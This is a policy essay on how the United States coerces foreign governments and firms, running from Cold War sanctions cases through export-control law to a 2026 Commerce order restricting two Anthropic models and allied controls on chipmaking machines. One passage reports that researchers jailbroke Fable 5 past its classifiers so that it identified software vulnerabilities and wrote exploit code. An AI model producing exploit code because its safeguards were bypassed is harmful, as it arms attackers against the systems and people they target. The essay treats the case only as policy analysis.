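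South Korea and Taiwan both relied heavily on American arms and trade, and had started their nuclear programmes before the new laws, when sanctions looked unlikely. In the thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller argues that a credible threat can stop an existing programme under those conditions, because the government learns that it has underestimated the risk. Macdonald suggests another reason for Taiwan's delay. Taipei may have believed the threats but expected Washington to abandon it whether or not it complied, and it may have hoped to keep the work secret. Washington was then moving towards recognising Beijing, so this fear was reasonable.

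Pakistan had a stronger motive and less reason to believe the threat. India, its main rival, had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Washington cut off aid in the late 1970s, and France, under American pressure, backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium with centrifuges instead. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help and resumed the aid, while Pakistan continued its nuclear work. Andrew Coe argues in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable that American inducements failed because Pakistan expected to receive them whatever it did. Washington cut off aid again in 1990, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

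North Korea had almost no trade with the United States and received no American military protection, so Washington had little to take away. It got further with a 1994 agreement, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in return for promised benefits, including some sanctions relief. Miller writes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits and that North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme. The United States abandoned the agreement, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

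Miller thinks Washington has since made its own threats less effective by punishing countries that had complied. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement when Washington reimposed sanctions in 2018.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

Washington can also press companies, which is often easier because managers care mainly about profits and have less reason than governments to worry about looking weak.

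In 1981 several European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law that December, the Reagan administration blamed Moscow and suspended licences for exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) reports that European governments had about five hours' warning. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms working under American licences.

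Washington had strong leverage over these firms. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy built compressors with General Electric technology, and they had agreed to follow American rules when reselling that technology. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), only one other licensee, the French company Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors they needed. Its licence barred it from selling them to third countries.

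The companies began to comply. Their governments complained but did little until the end of July, when Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that it was wrong for one powerful country to stop firms fulfilling existing contracts. The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire* reports that Britain then invoked its Protection of Trading Interests Act, France ordered two companies to deliver, and West Germany formally asked its firms to do the same. One of the French companies was Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company according to the law review note *Dresser Industries*. The French government threatened to requisition its facilities if the company refused to deliver.

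In August a French freighter sailed for Riga with three compressors aboard. Washington immediately banned exports of American goods and technology to the two French manufacturers, according to the press report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*. It soon punished the other firms too. The penalties also hurt American companies that did business with the punished firms, and members of Congress began discussing a law to reverse the measures. Reagan had already refused to stop American grain sales to the Soviet Union, which suggested to Europeans that he would not accept much economic pain at home.

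On 13 November Reagan dropped both the June extension and the original ban on pipeline equipment. He said the allies had reached an understanding, but the British and French foreign ministers denied there had been a bargain. European firms signed another $1.5 billion of Soviet contracts in the next six months.

Nephew describes an earlier episode that may have made Europeans more suspicious. In 1981 Japan agreed, at Reagan's request, that Komatsu would not complete a sale of pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days later the US Commerce Department gave Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, a licence for the same export. An allied chip toolmaker with American rivals would have good reason to worry about losing sales to them in the same way.

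### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Western governments disagreed about gas pipelines, but they shared a list of goods with military uses that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc without approval. They drew up the list in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members included Japan and most of NATO. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agreed on the list unanimously, and each government enforced it through its own export licences.

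In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. CoCom export controls prohibited the sale, so the company misdescribed the machines to the Japanese licensing authorities. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the control equipment. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the deal to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The affair became public in 1987, and American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines.

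This time the allied governments cooperated. Tokyo barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, prosecuted two of its employees and raised the penalties for illegal exports. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway tightened its controls too. The US Senate voted by a large majority to ban Toshiba's products from the American market, but American companies that relied on Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban. In 1988 Congress passed a much narrower law that banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and restricted the parent company's sales to the US government.

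Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule that the two companies broke, so Washington was asking them to enforce it, which is a smaller demand than a new policy. The threat to Toshiba's American sales probably made Tokyo act faster and more firmly, but by then the machines were in the Soviet Union.

### The European firms that left Iran

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that had limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The European governments that had signed it wanted to keep it. The American sanctions that returned later that year included secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign parties for dealing with a sanctioned target even when the deal has no link to the United States. A European firm that traded with Iran could lose its American business.

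The EU responded in August 2018 by updating its Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, to cover the new measures. The statute forbids European firms to comply with the listed American laws, bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets firms sue for losses the sanctions cause. But the European Commission can exempt a firm if disobeying those laws would seriously damage it.

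Large firms left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its stake in a big gas project after failing to get an American waiver. It had spent less than €40 million on the project, but had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States and used American banks in over 90% of its financing. Siemens, Maersk and the owner of Peugeot also stopped or cut back their Iranian business. SWIFT, the Belgian payments network, suspended several Iranian banks.

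The statute was also hard to enforce, because a firm could say it was leaving for ordinary commercial reasons. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in 2021, after a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary ended its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank. The court held that a firm normally needs no reason to end a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. The court also told national judges to weigh the losses the firm might suffer if it stayed.

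France, Germany and Britain tried to replace the lost payment channels. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that would balance European exports to Iran against imports from it, so that money would not have to cross the Iranian border. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. Even if it had handled more trade, it could not have made up for Total losing access to the American market.

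The sanctions compelled European companies to leave Iran, which deprived the country of trade and investment, but they did not make the Iranian government accept Trump's terms. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment.

### When firms yield and their governments do not

In both 1982 and 2018, companies moved to comply with Washington while their governments objected. The governments got them to change course in 1982 but not in 2018, partly because they intervened differently. In 1982, France gave named companies direct orders and threatened to take over a factory. The Blocking Statute used in 2018 was a general prohibition with exemptions, and no European government threatened to requisition Total.

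European firms also had more to lose by 2018. Nephew finds that trade with Europe had become less important to the United States since the early 1980s, while American business had become more important to France and Germany. British companies held about a third of their foreign investment in the United States by the mid-2010s. Nephew thinks this exposure is the most likely explanation for Europe's weak resistance, but reports another from conversations with European officials in May 2018. The officials were worried about terrorism and Russia and did not want to test Trump's commitment to defending Europe.

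The American threats also harmed Americans much less in 2018 than in 1982. European firms shipped the equipment in 1982, so the United States had to carry out its threats, and American companies suffered. Most large firms left Iran in 2018 before the United States had to punish them.

Three famous disputes cannot establish a general pattern, and Toshiba Machine is a partial counterexample, because it secretly broke a rule that its own government had accepted. In other cases, nobody can tell how much compliance came from pressure and how much from agreement. European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, when the United States was threatening to cut buyers off from its financial system. But the EU had adopted its own ban, and Nephew notes that the French president was discussing one three weeks before the American legislation passed.

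Still, a government's protests and even its laws may not protect a firm from American pressure if the firm depends heavily on the American market. A government that gives direct orders, or is ready to take over the business, can make it much harder for the firm to comply with Washington. Beijing could do this to a Chinese AI developer more easily than Paris could to Total, because the developer would probably have less American business to lose.

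### How AI differs

Nuclear weapons programmes earn no revenue, but a leading AI model can bring in billions of dollars and has civilian uses that voters want, so a country would lose more by giving up advanced AI, at least commercially. South Korea and Taiwan also received American military support that partly made up for not having a bomb. A government asked to forgo advanced AI might want a comparable guarantee, and it is unclear what the United States could offer besides access to American models, which it could later withdraw.

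Miller's most encouraging result is about countries that had not yet started nuclear programmes. The leading AI developers already have models, chips and trained staff, so demanding that they stop looks more like the 22 attempts to halt existing nuclear programmes, of which three succeeded. Threats might work better at preventing something a developer has not yet begun, such as a much larger data centre.

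Coercion may also work too slowly for AI. About half of the sanctions cases in TIES ended within a year, but the average lasted 2.4 years, and Taiwan's nuclear programme took more than a decade to end. AI developers often release a new model within months of the last. If a threat took two years to work, rivals could already have matched the capability it was meant to prevent.

Software is also much easier to spread than a turbine. France could have kept the three compressors in Le Havre until the ship sailed, and even after Toshiba Machine's sale the Soviet Union had only a limited number of milling machines, but no government can stop an open-weight model from spreading once people have copied it.

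Advanced chips and the machines that make them are closer to the equipment in the Cold War cases, but their suppliers want to sell them. Jayita Sarkar argues in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable that Washington struggled to control the nuclear trade in the 1970s and 1980s because allied governments and their firms were determined to export, and because the technology had both civilian and military uses. AI chips also have both uses, and they have far more customers.

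## Legal powers over foreign firms, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In 1982 the Reagan administration had power over European compressor makers because they had signed contracts for General Electric technology. The US Commerce Department no longer needs such a contract. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. If an item falls under these regulations, a seller anywhere in the world may need an American licence, depending on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use.

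Several tests determine which foreign-made items fall under the regulations. Suppose a Dutch company builds a lithography machine in the Netherlands and wants to sell it for $60 million to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The machine contains $12 million of American parts, including its light source. The figures are invented, but companies such as ASML face the same rules.

### A Dutch machine with American parts

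The regulations cover everything in the United States, including goods in transit, and everything made there, wherever it is now. The Dutch machine falls into neither category, but a spare light source in the company's Dutch warehouse is American-made, so the company has to check American law before sending it to China. Lithography machines need parts for many years, so a government that controls the spares can eventually affect machines whose export it had no power to block.

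A foreign-made product also falls under the regulations if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled American content. To calculate the share, the company adds up the value of the American parts that would need a licence if sent to the same country on their own, then divides by the product's price. The usual limit is 25%, or 10% for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. If a $60 million machine contains $12 million of American parts, and $9 million of those would need a licence for China, the share is 15%, which is below the limit. For Iran, nearly all $12 million would count, so the share would be about 20%, or about twice the limit.

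For some goods the limit is zero. Since 2023, any controlled American content has brought certain advanced lithography machines under US law if they are going to a factory that makes advanced chips. The zero limit does not apply if the exporting country has its own export controls on the machine. The Netherlands now does, so the ordinary 25% limit applies to the Dutch company.

The foreign direct product rule can cover a machine with no American parts. It applies to certain products made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. Commerce has written several versions for different goods, destinations and buyers. The versions it issued in December 2024 for chipmaking equipment can apply if a machine merely contains a chip made with American tools. Almost every modern chip is made with such tools, and a lithography machine contains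 many chips.

The Dutch machine therefore meets this test, but it still needs no American licence because Commerce exempted shipments from certain countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea was not among them, so the company would need a licence to ship the same machine from a Korean warehouse. Washington could withdraw the exemption, and supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, want to use that threat to make allies tighten their own controls.

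The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. If Commerce lists the Chinese factory, sellers need a licence to send it items the regulations already cover, such as the American spare parts. Listing alone does not bring a foreign machine under American law, so for some firms, including Huawei, Commerce has combined the listing with a broader version of the foreign direct product rule.

Other rules apply to people. In October 2022 Commerce barred "US persons" from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when all the equipment was foreign. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, anyone in the United States, and American companies. A year later Commerce exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or in certain friendly countries. An American engineer employed by the Dutch company may therefore help install the machine,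 but one employed by a Chinese toolmaker may not.

Under the rule on deemed exports, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, the company's Californian subsidiary would be exporting to China if it showed controlled drawings of the light source to a Chinese engineer on a work visa.

Besides issuing these public rules, Commerce can send one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It has done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and the letters often come before a public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Nvidia received such letters in 2025. Commerce could send one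 to the Californian maker of the light source to stop its deliveries for a particular Chinese factory. But the letters apply only to items that already fall under the regulations, so Commerce could not use one to restrict a machine that every other test had left outside them.

The Dutch company can ship its machine without an American licence, largely because Washington has chosen to leave the decision to the Dutch government. The company has much less freedom with the American spare parts.

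### What Washington can enforce

A person who wilfully breaks the regulations can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. Commerce can also impose a civil penalty, without a criminal trial, of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For the $60 million machine, the maximum would be $120 million.

A denial order prohibits everyone, including foreigners, from supplying the offender with items that fall under the regulations, so a large foreign firm may fear it more than a fine. The Commerce Department used one to cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American supplies in 2018.

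ASML would be badly exposed to such penalties. It owns a maker of light sources in San Diego, employs thousands of Americans and sells machines to Intel. The Commerce Department could fine the subsidiary or block shipments of its parts, and prosecutors could charge managers who travel to the United States. American officials could do all this without the Dutch government's help, though it might object.

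The US government would have little direct leverage over a Chinese toolmaker with no American parts, customers, assets or staff. American law might still cover its machine because of one chip inside. The Commerce Department could fine the company, but would probably never collect the money. It could also add the company to the Entity List, but that would do little harm to a firm that buys nothing American. American investigators could not visit its factory unless the Chinese government agreed. The US government would do better to press the company's suppliers or banks, if any of them needed American goods or dollars.

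Even where the regulations work, they mainly let Washington permit or forbid a transfer. They give it no general power to tell a foreign firm how to train its models or test them for safety. But the Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, such as reporting or security measures, and a buyer that wants the goods badly enough will accept those conditions.

### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. It sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models.

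Anthropic had released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

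Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told the government about the jailbreak.

Senior officials then held several hours of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official as saying that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused.

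Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Its main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in San Francisco.

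Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, says both models were off by midnight. The institute notes that users can register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location with commercial software. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

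That evening Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company was complying with the order but disagreed with it. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to all developers would essentially stop them from releasing new frontier models. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

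Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that these took the best tools away from people defending computer systems. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked, among other things, whether unrestricted models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

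Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

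On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including foreign ones.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocked harmless programming requests more often too. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and substantial compute. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed,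 but the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that he set no criteria or procedure for doing so.

In 18 days the government had changed how a commercial model behaved and gained a role in testing its successors.

It is harder to say whether the order made anyone safer. Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. The company reports that every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including an older, smaller Claude model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, hackers lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

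The administration may have had other motives. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

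### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Paris used Fable 5, they sent a prompt over the internet and got text back, while the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, stayed on the servers. Export law deals mainly with possession of technology, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) describes what crosses the border in such cases as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

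Commerce used to hold that remotely using software in the cloud was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions that said so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies have relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce currently lacks that power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

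The order's ban on access by foreigners inside the United States depended on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release. Commerce explained in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not count as receiving it, and that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology behind it. Someone chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

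Commerce's best reply is probably that a competitor could copy some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Yet giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, so the possibility of distillation alone should not make access to a model a deemed export.

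That is a strong argument about the text of the regulations, but distillation may still be the greater policy concern because it can be automated and repeated across thousands of accounts.

A narrower theory treats a model's individual answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this could cover an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help develop. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

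Controlling the weights would be legally simpler, because they are the technology itself. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department briefly put the weights of some advanced models on its control list, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in 2025. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. Fable 5's ordinary users never received the weights, so the control would not have affected them.

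Lutnick's legal grounds raised further doubts. He relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet he barred every foreigner, including British hospital staff. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might want these models but knows of no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis. Lutnick also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that comes with it.

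The Treasury could instead try sanctions law, which it already uses to bar Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which ended the dispute for users but left the legal question unresolved. Commerce addressed remote access again in a November 2026 rule that matters most for countries hosting American chips.

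The order's weak legal basis made little difference in June. Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its managers faced possible criminal penalties. Even if the company expected to win in court, it could lose more by fighting the order than by complying and negotiating. A government with this much power over a company can often get its way before a judge rules on whether it acted legally.

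### OpenAI's limited release

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told the news site Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

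OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of arrangement permanent, saying it kept the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners". OpenAI said it had agreed to the arrangement because this looked like the best way to achieve a broad release within weeks.

Government testers then examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the release a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted" and pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

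The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The threat probably made refusal look riskier to OpenAI, but it cannot fully explain why the company accepted limits on its release. According to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. It might have accepted some limits even without the threat, though nobody outside the company can say how many. A threat that worked by discouraging refusal would leave no order or penalty in the record.

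### How allies reacted

Lutnick's order cut off citizens of allied countries, including several that share intelligence with Washington, but asked nothing of their governments. Before the order, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off in June. When Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

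The order came just before a G7 summit in the French Alps. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, insisted that Europe was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Politicians ranging from the centrist Gabriel Attal to the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

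The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European officials discussed access with the White House because Anthropic could not restore it without the US government's permission.

Allied governments were already trying to reduce their reliance on American technology before the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen European chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Just before the order, Canada published a strategy that promised Canadians more choice of AI tools through partnerships with like-minded countries. The order gave such plans more political support. Within three days, the French government's advisory council on AI published proposals for greater European autonomy. A week after the order, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from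 Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies.

None of these steps gives Europe a replacement for Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts called the order a wake-up call but disagreed on what to do. European AI companies have fallen behind, and the continent lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. Data centres take years to build, and a European developer would probably fill them with American-designed chips, so it would depend on American hardware instead of American models. That might still be an improvement, because the US government cannot switch off a chip in a French data centre as easily as it can order Anthropic to stop serving French users.

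The order may also have weakened future American threats. The allies did nothing to provoke the cut-off and could not have prevented it, so they now have some reason to think that good behaviour offers little protection. The effect may be small, since the models were available again within three weeks. But a European ministry choosing an AI supplier for the next ten years might reasonably pay extra for one that the US government cannot shut down.

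### Reaching a foreign developer

By pressing an American company, Washington tightened a safeguard for users all over the world without asking any other government. Fable 5's new classifier works the same way for a programmer in Nairobi as for one in Chicago. This power is considerable because American companies produce most of the leading models, but it lasts only as long as users prefer those models to the alternatives.

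The US government has no comparable power over Moonshot. Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, if Anthropic's tests are right, but the Commerce Department could not have made Moonshot add a classifier or withdraw the model. Moonshot's managers are in China, and the Chinese government would decide whether they could cooperate. Commerce could threaten to cut off any American chips or cloud services the company still used, but the United States already restricts the best chips.

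A European developer would be easier to pressure. Mistral, in Paris, depends on American-designed chips, and the Commerce Department could make further supplies conditional on safety tests. Mistral might accept, unless the French government ordered it to refuse, as it ordered Dresser France to do in 1982. The June order doesn't show whether this would work, because Lutnick made no demands of foreign developers.

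Restricting American models may help developers that Washington cannot control. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models made up about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from less than 2% of the platform's traffic in late 2024. OpenRouter is only one platform, and low prices explain much of the growth. Still, a company that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model that evening.

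## Allied suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines

Lutnick's June order imposed no requirements on foreign companies, but since 2018 American governments have pressed ASML, Tokyo Electron and other allied makers of chipmaking machines to sell less to China. No American government has publicly asked the Netherlands or Japan to limit its own AI, which would be a much greater sacrifice for either country. The record on chipmaking machines therefore shows how allies respond to a fairly mild demand aimed at a country that worries them too.

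### One machine in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send a Chinese customer an EUV machine worth about $150 million. The Trump administration first looked for a way to block the sale on its own. US export law would have covered the machine if at least 25% of it had been American, but the Commerce Department found that the share was lower, so American officials had to persuade the Dutch to block it.

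American officials held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. An American official also reportedly reminded Dutch diplomats that ASML's machines cannot run without American parts. Neither government announced any American offer in return.

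The Dutch government then let the licence lapse, about a year after the talks began, and ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China. This cost the company little, because the machine was worth roughly 1% of its sales that year and chipmakers elsewhere were waiting for EUV machines.

### Matching the American rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American toolmakers from supplying Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell to those factories, so Washington asked both governments to adopt similar rules. The three countries reached an agreement in late January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July. On 1 September, almost 11 months after the American rules, the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by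 shining light through a film of water.

Slow negotiations give the target time to prepare, and Chinese chipmakers used that time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% (€10.2 billion) in 2024. Its share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40% in each of the next two years. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase, because customers elsewhere had cut their orders and Chinese factories were also expanding production of older, unrestricted chips.

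The Dutch rules left out two older immersion lithography models. In October 2023 the Commerce Department claimed authority over shipments of these models to advanced Chinese factories, under a rule covering machines with any American content. By the summer of 2024 American officials also wanted allies to stop maintaining machines already in China, and warned that they might extend the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron if the allies did not do more.

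In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for two older ASML models. ASML called this a technical change, because it had already needed American licences for the same shipments. The change gained Washington little but returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government. In December the US Commerce Department issued broader rules for chipmaking equipment and exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment to their own control list in April 2025.

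These steps did not close the gap, because the Dutch government can still approve DUV machines for Chinese factories that make older chips, and ASML still maintains machines in China. A factory can use DUV machines to print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. The machines are also a large business for ASML, which sold 279 of them in 2025, along with 48 of the newest EUV machines, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

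The Dutch gave up one EUV sale within about a year, took longer to restrict newer DUV machines, and are now resisting a demand that could affect a fifth of ASML's revenue. This is the pattern to expect if the cost of complying matters a great deal. But the Netherlands might have restricted some of these sales without American pressure, though probably later and less strictly. Its intelligence services had their own concerns about Chinese espionage, and ASML said in 2023 that a former employee in China had stolen company data.

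### Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers

Samsung makes about 40% of its NAND flash, the memory used for storage in phones and computers, in Xi'an, China. SK Hynix makes about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi. TSMC has a smaller plant in Nanjing. All three plants need American machines and parts, so the US export rules of October 2022 could have slowly shut them down.

The Commerce Department gave the three companies one-year exemptions. It made the Korean exemptions indefinite in October 2023 and TSMC's in 2024. In late summer 2025 it cancelled all of them, effective 31 December. The companies would then need licences, which Commerce said it would grant for running the plants but not for expanding or upgrading them. Around the new year it approved their supplies for 2026.

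Annual permission lets Washington add conditions at each renewal. But the Korean companies lost their indefinite permission even though they had kept to the earlier terms, so they have less reason to expect that compliance will protect them next time.

Washington has also offered subsidies. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC accepted them for factories in the United States, on terms that forbid recipients from expanding advanced production in China by more than 5% over ten years.

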